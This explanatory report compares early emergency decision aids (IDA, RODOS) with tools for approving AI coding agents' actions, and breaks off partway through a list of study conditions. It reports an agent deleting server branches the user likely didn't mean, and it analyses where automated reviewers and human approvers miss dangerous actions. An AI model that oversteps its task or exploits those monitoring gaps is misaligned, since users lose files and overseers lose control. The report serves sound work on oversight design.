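# What emergency decision support systems can teach the design of tools that advise people on approving AI actions

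## The two kinds of tool and the question of precedent

A decision support system is software that helps a person make a decision by supplying information, forecasts or suggested actions, while leaving the decision to that person. Cioca and Cioca's *Decision Support Systems used in Disaster Management* traces the idea to American university research in the 1950s and 1960s, and dates its emergence as a separate field to the mid-1970s. Emergency managers were among the early users, and they have since had such systems for floods, fires, chemical spills and nuclear accidents. More recently, people who must approve or reject an AI system's proposals to delete a file, send a message or change a running service have acquired the same general kind of software. Their tools raise problems that look much like those emergency managers met decades ago, and how far the old answers apply depends on how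 similar the problems are.

### A burning tanker and a delete command

*An Approach to the Intelligent Decision Advisor (IDA) for Emergency Managers*, which Gadomski, Bologna and colleagues presented at a conference in Delft in 1999, uses an example to explain IDA, their prototype adviser for an oil port. An oil tanker is on fire at a dock near storage tanks, and the port's emergency manager has to decide what the crews do next. The manager enters a goal into the program, such as keeping the neighbouring tanks below a critical temperature. The program suggests moving the tanker away from the dock and letting it burn, because fighting the fire at the dock keeps the rest of the port at risk. The manager can ask for a forecast of the port's state after any given action, and then decides.

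The other decision is made at a desk, by an engineer who has told an AI system to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of code, and a team usually keeps shared copies on a server and private copies on each member's machine. The AI system lists the branches on the server, builds a pattern that matches some of their names, and prepares a command to delete every match. If the engineer has left manual approval on, the command appears on the screen and runs only if the engineer approves it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post by Anthropic about its coding tool, adapts this case from an internal incident log. In that incident, the AI system issued the delete command, although the user may have meant only the private copies.

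The AI system in this story is an AI agent, an AI model that carries out a task by taking steps such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The engineer is its overseer, the person who may approve, refuse or stop its actions. An approval aid is any tool that informs or advises the overseer about a proposed action, such as a display of the lines a command would change, a plain-language account of what the command does, or a warning from a second AI model. Overseers need not be programmers. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases.

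### Supplying information and suggesting actions

A passive decision support system only supplies information. Examples include databases of dangerous materials, maps of a region, and EMISARI, which the US Office of Emergency Preparedness used from 1971 to pool reports from its regional offices. An active system also suggests what to do, ideally with the criteria behind the suggestion. If it uses AI methods to do this, it is an intelligent decision support system. IDA was one by the standards of 1999. Those standards have changed greatly since, so this report uses "proto-intelligent system" to mean an emergency adviser from before modern machine learning that reasons by rules, planning or retrieval of past cases.

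Gadomski and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of tool by how much work they leave to the user. Without support, a manager has to choose the data sources, pick out the relevant data and work out an action. With an active system, the manager only has to choose among the actions it offers. The argument for active systems was that emergencies produce more information than a stressed person can sort, and demand professional knowledge when it is hardest to recall. Passive systems also required regular training and a lot of searching through menus, and emergency managers were reluctant to do either.

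The two kinds of tool overlap more than their labels suggest. Cioca and Cioca describe a classification that Steven Alter proposed in 1980, which sorts decision support systems by "the degree to which the system's output can directly determine the decision". Its seven classes range from electronic filing cabinets, through simulation models, to programs that work out a suggested decision. A forecast that wind will carry smoke over a hospital within the hour doesn't recommend an action, but it leaves the manager with few reasonable options.

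Approval aids divide in the same way. Yan's prompts were passive because they described each action, including the data, recipient or amount involved, and deliberately made no recommendation. A label reading "high risk, refuse" would be active. Some software that sits in the same place on the screen makes the decision itself, so it is not decision support under the definition above. For example, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that allows actions it classes as safe and blocks those it classes as risky. The user gets manual prompts back only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, though the agent may also ask for the go-ahead after a single block. Such a check becomes relevant to approval aids when a case comes back to a person, who must then decide it.

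### Choosing a response and approving an action

An emergency manager starts from an event, such as a fire, and has to find a good response. There may be several to choose from, but sometimes the known responses are inadequate and responders have to improvise. *Decision support for improvisation during emergency response operations* (Mendonça, Beroggi and Wallace, 2001) describes an approach to supporting that improvisation, which was still being assessed at the Port of Rotterdam.

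An overseer decides whether an action that a machine has already chosen may go ahead, usually without seeing the alternatives it passed over. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents help scientists run computing workflows, and two of its modes show the difference this makes. In "assist" mode the agent only answers questions and proposes changes, and the user applies them, which is close to the port manager's position. In "approve" mode the agent applies the changes itself, and the user has to confirm the riskier ones. Even if the proposals were word for word the same in both modes, the user would go from applying them to answering yes or no at most.

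Overseers do have other options. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% reported watching the agent's output and stepping in when needed. At the prompt itself, however, overseers have few ways to answer. A plain "no" to the branch deletion could mean "delete nothing on the server" or "your pattern is wrong, try another", and an agent that reads it the second way will soon propose a similar command. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, and they recommend that tools separate refusing a single action from refusing a whole approach. The port manager doesn't need this feature, because choosing to tow the tanker away already rules out fighting the fire at the dock.

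The roles are also divided differently. In the port, the software proposes actions and people carry them out. Gadomski and colleagues list firefighters, police officers, ships' captains and plant operators among those who execute a manager's orders, and any of them can question a strange order. An AI agent both proposes the action and performs it, so nobody after it can object. The approval aid, if there is one, comments on the agent's proposal as a third party. The proposal and the advice about it, which IDA delivered together, can therefore come from separate systems and conflict.

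### Unsafe approval and wrongful refusal

Because the overseer answers yes or no, they can make two kinds of error. They can approve an action that should have been refused (unsafe approval) or refuse one that should have been approved (wrongful refusal). Engineers who build automatic checks measure these errors as false negatives (dangerous actions let through) and false positives (harmless actions blocked).

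A little arithmetic shows how the errors pull against each other. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence the overseer has, that the action ought to be refused. Let *U* be the cost of an unsafe approval and *W* the cost of a wrongful refusal. Approving has an expected cost of *pU*, and refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Refusal is the better answer whenever

*p* > *W* / (*U* + *W*).

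If wiping the team's branches would be 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, the engineer should refuse as soon as the chance of a mistake exceeds 1%. An approval aid can improve the engineer's estimate of *p*. It can also help with *U*, for instance by showing whether the team could restore the branches afterwards, which is largely why Salerno and colleagues want tools to make reversibility clearer. *W* is often small for coding agents. In Anthropic's system, a false positive typically leads to one retry, after which the agent usually finds another path. The port manager's problem has no such single threshold, because the manager has to compare the expected losses of several responses, including doing nothing. The manager errs by picking a response when a better one is available.

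Reporting only unsafe approvals or only wrongful refusals can make almost any tool look good, since an overseer who refuses everything never approves anything unsafe. Yan therefore reports both. Participants saw 18 actions, 11 that were necessary for the assigned task and 7 that went beyond it. Participants who had to approve each action individually blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones, so they wrongly approved roughly 40% of the former and wrongly refused 6% of the latter.

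The 40% needs careful interpretation, though, because the study scores approvals against what the task authorises, which Yan explicitly distinguishes from what a person would like. One of the seven overreaching actions was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, and 30 of these 34 participants allowed it. They may have been careless, or they may equally have thought the call was a nice touch. Only 12 of the 34 let the assistant read private messages. A rate of unsafe approval always depends on somebody's view of what should have been refused. When an assistant serves one person's wishes, that is much harder to establish than how much heat a burning port can tolerate.

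### Actions, tasks and models

People approve AI behaviour at several levels. The smallest is the single action, such as the delete command. The next is the whole task, which a person can approve in advance by accepting a plan, or afterwards by accepting the finished work. A higher level is the release of a model, where a company decides whether to make an AI system available to users. A release decision can take weeks of testing and involve many people, so it is more like licensing a chemical plant than fighting a fire in one.

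How carefully people review an AI's work at one level is a poor guide to how carefully they review it at another. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans they see. These rates don't show how many of the answers were right, since most single actions are probably harmless and a user may reject a plan because it is clumsy, not because it is dangerous. Wu and colleagues compared how the same developers reviewed code and actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference was not statistically significant. These figures are self-reported, but people have little obvious reason to exaggerate their own inattention.

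The discussion below focuses mainly on single actions, where a person decides whether one specific proposal goes ahead, sometimes with the help of an on-screen aid. This is about the closest AI oversight comes to the manager with an adviser. Automatic checks are taking over many of these decisions, and those left to people are likely to be harder. Anthropic makes its automatic check the default but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that real customers depend on.

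### The argument from precedent

To say that designers of approval aids should learn from emergency management is to make an argument with three premises:

1. A certain lesson held in emergency management.
2. It held there because of certain conditions.
3. Those conditions also hold in AI oversight.

If all three are true, there is good reason to expect the lesson to hold for approval aids too. It could still fail if AI oversight involves something that emergencies don't. Unlike a fire, for example, an AI might choose its actions based on what its overseer is likely to approve.

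Each premise can fail. The evidence for the first is often weaker than the confident tone of the older literature suggests. Gadomski and colleagues call IDA a demonstration system and ran it only on a simulated emergency, so its design shows what capable engineers thought would help but is not evidence that it did. The second premise is a causal claim, and field experience rarely isolates causes. Enthusiasts for precedent tend to skip the third, which each later section tests for one group of lessons. If the third premise fails for a lesson, that lesson may still be true for AI, but it needs support from something other than the emergency record.

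The oldest lesson in the field is that the user should keep control. Cioca and Cioca put it first in their list of standard characteristics, which draws on a review of 350 sources. It is more a consensus among designers than a measured result, but we can accept it here. One plausible reason it held is that emergency managers knew things that no database contained, such as what their own and neighbouring organisations could really do. This raises the question of whether an overseer also knows things that the software does not.

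The overseer often lacks knowledge of the agent's workings, but usually knows more than anyone about the purpose of the task. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed admitted to understanding only the output and whatever else was observable. The engineer, however, knows which branches "old branches" meant. This fits Anthropic's experience with its automatic check, which, in most of the missed cases its staff examined, had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user's words covered the action. So the condition holds for questions of intent, but much less well for questions about what a command will do inside a system the overseer cannot see. The precedent therefore gives decent support to asking people what they wanted, but much less to relying on them to recognise a dangerous command.

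## How early emergency advisers worked out their advice

One way to leave users in control is to split the work between them and the software. In IDA, the oil-port adviser, and RODOS, a European system for nuclear accidents, people choose a goal or say how much they mind each kind of harm, and the software works out what the available actions would lead to. Whether an AI agent's overseer could work like this depends on the details of the split, which is less clear-cut than this summary suggests.

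### Inside IDA

The Italian research agency ENEA built IDA in a one-year project with an institute in Trento and the University of Rome "La Sapienza". IDA consists of three programs, which its designers called agents only because each carries out a fixed class of tasks by itself. They have little in common with today's AI agents. InfoProvider keeps the facts of the emergency in a Microsoft Access database, with tables for the objects in the port, the crews and equipment, the possible goals and the possible actions. The Planner works out what to do. DirectAdvisor is the manager's interface, a map surrounded by tables and buttons.

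The port in the database is very simplified. IDA describes each object with a few variables, each of which can take only a few values. A tank's temperature is either above or below a critical level, and its foam cover runs from 0 (none) to 3 (complete). Other variables record whether its contents have spilled, how full it is and how much heat it is absorbing from a nearby fire. Even so, a tank's eight variables allow 10,240 states, and the six tanks of the test port together allow about 10<sup>24</sup>. Nobody could write down a response to each of those in advance, which is a good reason to have a planner.

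Somebody had to write down the actions, each with preconditions that must hold before crews can use it and effects on the variables. Gadomski and colleagues use the example of spreading foam on a tank. If the contents have spilled, there is a risk of fire, and the tank has no foam on it, the action removes the risk and sets the foam cover to 3. If the tank has no foam and is taking heat at level 3, 4 or 5, the action lowers the heat to level 2. This format comes from STRIPS, an early AI planning system. IDA's designers added a probability to each change, because the same action in the same state can turn out differently. Each entry also includes the action's minimum duration, the equipment it needs and a rough cost from 0 to 3.

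### Planning when outcomes are uncertain

The Planner treats the emergency as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of someone who acts step by step without knowing for sure what each step will do. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the port got into that state. The aim is a policy, a rule that gives the best action for every state. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation:

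*V*(*s*) = max<sub>*a*</sub> [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ<sub>*s*′</sub> *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s*′) ]

*s* is the present state of the port and *a* is an action. *R*(*s*, *a*) is the immediate reward for taking that action in that state, which is negative if the action causes a loss. *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the action turns state *s* into state *s*′, and Σ sums over all the states that might follow. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones, and max means choosing the action that makes the bracket largest. *V*(*s*) is the total reward the manager can expect from state *s* onwards by choosing the best action at every step.

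*V* appears on both sides of the equation because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it. A program therefore has to start from a guess and improve it. IDA's Planner stores an estimate of the whole bracket for each state and action, usually written *Q*(*s*, *a*). Its design resembles Dyna-Q, a method that improves these estimates using both real events and a simulated environment. In each simulated step, the program tries an action, draws an outcome from the model, and shifts the stored estimate a little towards the reward plus the value of the resulting state.

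IDA can use case-based reasoning, which means solving a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and reusing its solution. Its case memory contains *Q* estimates from earlier problems, so the Planner can start from one of those instead of from nothing. Gadomski and colleagues say only that this may speed up the calculation, but a textbook method shows roughly how much it could help. If a program repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state, each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less. With γ = 0.9, it can take 44 passes to bring an error of 100 below 1, but only 22 if the error starts at 10. Both starting points eventually lead to the same values, so a poorly matched case affects the result only if someone stops the calculation early, as a person dealing with a ship fire might well do.

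Past cases can also influence the advice more directly. *Cases on Fire* (Ricci, Avesani and Perini, 1999) describes a planner for forest fires in which an old case supplies a draft solution and a second component filters it to make it feasible. A poor precedent therefore affects the plan itself, and the filter has to catch the problem.

### The tanker fire in numbers

A session with IDA repeats a cycle of steps. The manager enters a fact, such as a fire on a tanker at the dock, and IDA shows the updated state of the port. The manager picks a goal from a list, and IDA presents a plan as a sequence of actions. The manager decides what to order and later enters what happened. If an action has failed, the manager can ask for another plan for the same goal or pick a different goal.

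Invented numbers show what the Planner contributes. Suppose that fighting the fire at the dock loses 5 (in millions of euros, say) if it works and 220 if the fire spreads, and that the chance of spreading is 0.3. Towing the tanker away and letting it burn loses 20, or 220 if the fire spreads anyway, which has a chance of 0.05. The expected losses are:

- Fighting: 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 220 = 69.5
- Towing: 0.95 × 20 + 0.05 × 220 = 30

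Towing is better by a wide margin, although it gives up the ship. But this result depends heavily on the 0.3 chance that the fire spreads while crews fight it at the dock. If that chance is *q* instead, fighting has an expected loss of 5 + 215*q*, which is below towing's 30 when *q* is below about 0.12. A fire officer who knows that the crews have just put out a similar fire might reasonably put the chance at 0.1, and then the manager should fight.

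The answer also depends on what the manager cares about. Suppose the tanker is somebody's only ship, and the manager therefore rates the loss from letting it burn at 65 instead of 20. The expected loss from towing rises to 72.75, which makes fighting the fire slightly better, although the fire itself hasn't changed. A program with a perfect model of burning oil couldn't have calculated the new rating, because it is a judgement about what matters.

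So far a pocket calculator would do. A planner becomes useful when actions follow one another. Go back to the original losses, and suppose the crews spread foam for fifteen minutes first. There is a 0.5 chance that the fire goes out, a 0.05 chance that it spreads, and a 0.45 chance that it is still burning at the dock. If it is still burning, fighting on has an expected loss of about 124 (assuming the chance of spreading over the whole fight is still 0.3), while towing still has one of 30. The best plan from that point is to tow, so the expected loss of "foam first, then tow if necessary" is

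0.5 × 5 + 0.05 × 220 + 0.45 × 30 = 27.

This beats both original plans. The 30 in the last term is the *V*(*s*′) of the Bellman equation with its sign reversed. The value of trying foam includes the value of the best action if foam fails.

### What IDA left unfinished

The manager set the goals in IDA partly because the software meant to choose them wasn't ready. In the designers' full scheme, new data would update the software's information, which would activate stored preferences. The preferences would produce a goal, and the software would then retrieve the knowledge needed to plan for it. But the preferences module needed more theoretical work, so the designers postponed it to a second version, which was to have "a goal choice". In its place they used a fixed list of goals, though the manager could add, delete and reorder goals with buttons on the screen.

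Giving an action a cost of 2 on a scale from 0 to 3 is a value judgement, and so is deciding how to weigh costs against benefits. Gadomski and colleagues acknowledge that their planning method contained such judgements implicitly, and they hoped to separate them out later. A manager who picked "keep the neighbouring tanks cool" therefore also accepted the trade-offs behind that plan, possibly without seeing them.

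IDA also remained a demonstration. In the later journal account, *Towards intelligent decision support systems for emergency managers*, Gadomski, Bologna and colleagues conclude that the results confirmed their scheme of information, preferences and knowledge. This finding concerns how to organise software and doesn't show how well port managers decide.

### RODOS, from release to dose

RODOS (Real-time On-line Decision Support) is a much better test of the idea because it went into service. Work began in late 1990, and by 1998 about 40 institutes in some 20 countries were taking part, according to *RODOS* (Ehrhardt and Weis, 1998), a collection of papers from the project. European governments had chosen different protective measures after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which did a lot to damage public confidence. The project's overriding aim was a more consistent response to any future accident.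 *Multi-model ensemble analysis of JRODOS atmospheric dispersion models for nuclear emergency planning* (Ahmed, Schichtel and colleagues, 2026) reports that emergency centres around the world use the current version, JRODOS.

The calculation begins with the source term, which is the amount, type and timing of the radioactive material released. A dispersion model combines this with weather data to estimate where the material travels and settles. Dose models then estimate how much radiation people would receive from the air, the ground and their food. The next models repeat the estimate with protective measures in place, such as evacuation, sheltering indoors or iodine tablets, and calculate each measure's cost and how much radiation exposure it would prevent.

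In the first hours of an emergency, the software mostly compares doses with thresholds. It divides the map into cells and flags those where the projected dose exceeds the level at which national rules call for action. Ahmed and colleagues use a former German threshold for evacuation, a radiation dose of 100 millisieverts over seven days in the open air. The flagged cells make up the proposed evacuation area, and the authorities decide what to do.

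The source term is the least reliable input, because nobody knows it early in an accident. This also limited the forecasts of SPEEDI, Japan's counterpart to RODOS, during the Fukushima accident of 2011. ENSI's *Dispersion models* (2025) explains that Switzerland's nuclear regulator partly works around the problem by running JRODOS every hour for every Swiss site, with a nominal release of one becquerel per second (a becquerel is the amount of radioactive material in which one atom decays per second on average). Since concentrations downwind scale with the amount released, these runs show which way a plume would go before anyone knows the size of the release. In a real incident, the regulator commits to having specific calculations ready within an hour of its emergency team being in place.

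### Two kinds of uncertainty

In a paper that Ehrhardt and Weis collected, the decision analyst Simon French separates uncertainty about facts from uncertainty about values. Measurements can show where the wind is blowing, but French thinks only discussion and clear thought help with questions about values, such as whether it is fair to evacuate villages but not a city in equal danger that nobody could evacuate in time.

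For the facts, French recommends Bayes' theorem:

*P*(θ | *x*) ∝ *P*(*x* | θ) *P*(θ)

θ is something unknown, such as the size of the release, and *x* is a new piece of data. *P*(θ) is the probability of each possible size before the data arrive, *P*(*x* | θ) is how probable the data would be if that size were correct, and *P*(θ | *x*) is the updated probability. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose, to invent a case, that engineers put the chance of a large release at 20%, and a detector then gives a reading five times as likely after a large release as after a small one. The odds go from 1 to 4 up to 5 to 4, so the chance of a large release is now about 56%. When the next reading arrives, the 56% serves as the new starting point. The method suits an emergency because data come in piecemeal, and because it treats an expert's opinion as one more piece of fallible data.

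RODOS also has to show the uncertainty to people in a hurry. *Evaluation strategies for nuclear and radiological emergency and post-accident management* (Hiete, Bertsch and colleagues, 2010) describes how it runs the chain many times with different release sizes and wind directions. The wind directions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30 degrees. At 20 kilometres from the plant, a wind 30 degrees off the forecast puts the centre of the plume about 10 kilometres to one side. The software turns the runs into a map of the probability that the dose will exceed the threshold for an action such as sheltering. The map has only six shades, which remain readable on a black-and-white printout.

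Advisers also cannot be sure which dispersion model to believe. Ahmed and colleagues ran three on the same inputs, using weather from all of 2024, for nuclear plants in the Netherlands, France and Switzerland. They then combined the resulting evacuation areas under three rules, which counted an area if any model included it, if most did, or only if all three did. The "any model" rule leaves fewer people in danger but leads to more needless evacuations, and the "all models" rule does the reverse. Whoever picks the rule is therefore making the kind of value judgement that French wanted to keep apart from the science, even though the rule looks like a technical setting.

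### Ranking strategies by weighted value

After the first days, the choices multiply and there is more time to think about them. For this phase RODOS has a ranking tool based on multi-attribute value theory, a method for comparing options that do well on some criteria and badly on others. Geldermann, Bertsch and colleagues (2009), in *Multi-criteria Decision Support and Evaluation of Strategies for Nuclear Remediation Management*, give the formula, which in slightly different notation is

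*V*(*a*) = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *w*<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*).

*V*(*a*) is the overall value of strategy *a* (unrelated to the *V* of the Bellman equation). Each *i* is a criterion, such as cost. *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) is the strategy's score on that criterion, from 0 to 1, and *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the criterion's weight. The weights add up to 1. The weight on cost reflects how much it matters to go from the worst cost among the strategies to the best, compared with going from worst to best on the other criteria, rather than how important cost is in general. If all the strategies cost nearly the same, cost should get a small weight even from a very thrifty government.

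Geldermann and colleagues tried the tool at a workshop in Germany with 18 officials, politicians and experts. In the imagined accident, a plant released radioactive material for three hours, and the group had to choose among eight strategies for contaminated milk. RODOS supplied the doses, the costs and the amounts of waste. The participants estimated how acceptable each strategy would be to the public, to farmers and to the food industry. They then set the weights, giving the most to acceptance and the least, about 11.5% of the total, to radiological effectiveness. Effectiveness got so little weight because the rules would keep milk above the contamination limit off the market whatever the group decided, so the strategies differed little in how well they protected people who drank milk. Software probably could not have arrived at that weighting by itself.

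Switching the cows to clean feed immediately ranked first, and disposing of the milk ranked second. A sensitivity analysis then shows how far a weight can move before the top strategy changes. Suppose strategy A scores 0.9 on acceptance and 0.4 on everything else, while strategy B scores 0.5 and 0.7. If acceptance has weight *w*, A's total score is 0.4 + 0.5*w* and B's is 0.7 − 0.2*w*, so A ranks higher whenever *w* is above about 0.43. People who put the weight at 0.5 and at 0.8 don't need to settle their disagreement, because they would both choose A. In the German case, the group could have cut the weight on acceptance by about 26% before processing the milk became the top strategy.

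Changing one weight at a time can miss the effect of changing several together, so Hiete and colleagues describe an extension that varies all the uncertain inputs at random, thousands of times if necessary. In their example, also about milk, the option of clean feed from the start ranked first in 77% of the runs, and disposal ranked first in the other 23%.

The tool can also explain a ranking in English sentences. It describes a strategy's score on a criterion as "very poor" if the score is well below the average of the strategies being compared. The label is purely relative, so the worst of eight excellent strategies could get it.

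### Where the weighting runs into trouble

The formula contains a value judgement that no choice of weights can remove. *Nuclear Emergency Decision Support* (Argyris and French, 2017) compares two hypothetical strategies for cleaning up after an accident. One has a 50% chance of restoring both the towns and the countryside completely, and a 50% chance of restoring neither. The other is certain to restore exactly one of them, with each equally likely. Many people would prefer the certainty of saving something. But a method that adds up separate scores for town and countryside gives both strategies the same expected value, because each offers a 50% chance of success for the towns and a 50% chance for the countryside. Participants could discuss their preference, but the software could not take it into account.

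People also find it hard to supply weights. A trade-off between cost and averted radiation implies a price for a human life, and Argyris and French report that many people find such judgements impossible. Pressing a group for an exact figure tends to deepen its disagreements and can discredit the whole exercise. Argyris and French recommend asking for ranges instead, and narrowing a range only if the recommendation depends on it. This seems sensible, and it amounts to doing the sensitivity analysis at the start of the process.

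Even with ranges, the method takes time, and nobody has seriously proposed using it while a release is threatened or under way. The RODOS project ran five workshops in which emergency managers worked through the early hours of an imagined emergency. No group could state explicit criteria for its decisions, and the groups generally felt no need for help with ranking.

### Goals from people, consequences from machines

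Designers have concluded from systems like these that people should set the goals and weights, and the machine should work out the consequences. Min (2026), in a review of nuclear emergency management, still supports this view, arguing that models should structure the choices rather than prescribe the best one. The evidence for it is mostly subjective. Participants in the German workshop rated the method highly for training and for making decisions transparent, but nobody compared their decisions with those of a similar group that worked without it. The argument from principle is stronger, because managers need a machine to run a plume model but must judge for themselves what a ship or a village is worth.

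The division worked, so far as it did, for three reasons. People chose the goals explicitly, so everyone knew what a plan was for. The list of actions was short and somebody had written it in advance. Models of fire or radioactive plumes linked the actions to their results.

AI agents weaken the first of these considerably. "Clean up old branches" is a goal of sorts, but the agent that prepared the delete command had decided which branches counted as old, that the shared copies on the server were included, and that deleting everything matching a pattern was sensible. The port manager has just picked the goal that a plan serves, whereas the engineer who sees only the command has to guess the subgoals behind it. An approval aid for agents therefore has to show the person what the agent is currently trying to achieve, which IDA never had to do. Asking the person to approve a plan beforehand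 provides part of this information, but an agent can take up new subgoals after its plan is approved.

The list of possible actions is also open-ended. An agent with command-line access can run anything it can write, including a program it wrote a minute ago, whose preconditions and effects nobody can have recorded. Some consequences are still easy to work out. Software can list every branch that a pattern matches without deleting any, and that list is far more reliable than a forecast of a radioactive plume. But the list won't show that a colleague was planning to finish one of those branches next week. A modern AI model might make a decent guess at that, which no program in 1999 could have done, but the overseer can't inspect the guess the way an engineer could inspect IDA's entry for foam.

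A simpler reason that ranking fits approval badly is that the overseer usually has only one proposal to consider. A score such as *V*(*a*) is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other options. An aid could offer alternatives to compare with the deletion, such as archiving the branches or asking the engineer a question first. This would give the overseer some of the choice that the port manager had.

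The thresholds that RODOS uses in the first hours look like a better model. Authorities settle the value judgement in advance, when they have time to argue about it, and the software only has to flag the places where the dose exceeds the threshold. The overseer's rule for refusing has the same form, with a threshold that depends on how bad an unsafe approval or a wrongful refusal would be. A company could agree on rough values for these beforehand, so that nobody would have to invent them at the prompt. But RODOS can rely on a millisievert measuring the same thing in every village, while a lost branch, a leaked message and an unwelcome phone call have no common unit. The company would therefore need a separate threshold for each kind of harm. Somebody would have to list those kinds in advance, which is hard when nobody can list all the actions an agent might take.

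## How current tools help people approve AI actions

Anthropic's automatic check for Claude Code comes with more than twenty rules for blocking actions. They fall into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on things the agent has no basis to trust, and skipping review or interfering with other people's work. Because a program applies these rules, they help the overseer mainly by reducing the number of actions that need an answer. Much of companies' design work in 2026 likewise focuses more on when to interrupt a person than on what the person needs to know once interrupted.

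Tools now in use or being tested follow four designs. Some prompt the user to approve every action. In others, a second AI model approves some actions and passes the rest to a person. A third group applies rules that the user wrote in advance. A few experimental tools gather evidence about an action to help a person judge it. Most commercial products combine the first three designs.

### Asking about every action

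*Permission modes*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, describes a "manual" mode in which the agent stops to ask before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users can instead let the agent edit files in the project folder without asking, or turn off almost all the prompts. They can also have the agent write a plan and wait for their approval before changing any code. Manual mode was the usual default until August 2026, when Anthropic began replacing it with automated review.

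OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, asks for approval less often because it works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that the operating system enforces. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent can normally edit files and run commands in the project folder, but must ask before it changes a file elsewhere or uses the network. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI, in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox. Under manual approval, the other 720 would each have interrupted somebody.

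When coding agents ask for approval, people nearly always give it. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in March 2026 and at 97% in August. *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* (Giri and Raina, 2026) reports 97.1% for Amazon's coding tool, which asked before 15.8% of its actions in a sample week of command-line sessions. OpenAI has published a rate of 99.1% for approvals by its automated reviewer rather than by people.

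A high approval rate would be fine if nearly all requests should be approved and people rejected the rest. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% said they approve by default. Anthropic tested this more directly by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study and replacing the text of one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

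The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so the 13.6% may understate how well people protect their own files. I think the overlap is more informative.

The testers caught only six commands that the automatic check let through, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. But people add least in cases like this. A person or a program can refuse an obviously dangerous command without knowing what the user wanted, and the testers had no goals of their own for the software to misinterpret.

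### Letting a model answer first

Anthropic calls its automatic check "auto mode". Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run immediately, and so do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate AI model that allows or blocks them. The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, and is told to block when in doubt. It reasons about the case at length only if the quick answer is to block.

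The second look cut the false positive rate from 8.5% after the quick stage to 0.4% after the full process, measured on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. But it also raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. Anthropic accepted more unsafe approvals in exchange for far fewer wrongful refusals. The 17% amounts to about nine cases, so the true rate could be quite different.

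OpenAI's reviewer, a second Codex agent, grades requests to leave the sandbox by risk. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough evidence that the user authorised them, and the policy denies critical-risk actions. Of the current designs, this is the closest to the dose thresholds in RODOS, though it uses a model's judgement instead of a measurement. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and the other three reached the user. An approval aid for this system would have to support about three decisions in every 10,000 actions, and those decisions would presumably be difficult.

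Products differ in how they handle actions that the reviewer doesn't approve. Anthropic and OpenAI return the refusal to the agent with a reason, and involve the user mostly when the agent gets stuck. *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Copilot instead lets requests go ahead if its model classes them as clearly safe, and leaves all others to the user. Kiro's reviewer approves routine actions, blocks those it judges unsafe, and asks the user when it isn't sure.

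In principle, Kiro's arrangement seems to make the best use of a person's attention, because the person sees only the cases the reviewer flags as uncertain. But this depends on the reviewer flagging the cases it would otherwise get wrong. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Under Kiro's arrangement, a confident mistake like that would never reach the user.

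Users may also not know which approval system they are relying on. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents, and concluded that the commercial ones often make users choose between constant prompts and an automated reviewer they can neither inspect nor control. The choice was not always clear. With the Claude chatbot set to "needs approval", they watched it create an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had inferred permission from their request. Codex, by contrast, had an explicit switch for automated review. They tested the products in May and June 2026, and such details change quickly. Still, someone who expects a prompt before every action will assume that nothing has happened if no prompt appears.

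### Rules written in advance

A standing rule lets the user answer a question once, before the agent starts work, much as authorities set the RODOS thresholds in advance. But the rules developers write are often extremely broad. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command, and another 43% have rules such as one allowing every command that runs Python. These rules are nearly as broad, since a Python program can do almost anything.

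Trębacz and colleagues found similar rules inside OpenAI, including one that let Codex start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no approvals. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

Yan used the simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of them overreaching, to test whether rules in plain language would work better. Participants supervised it under one of three conditions:

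- Participants in the first group approved or refused every action.
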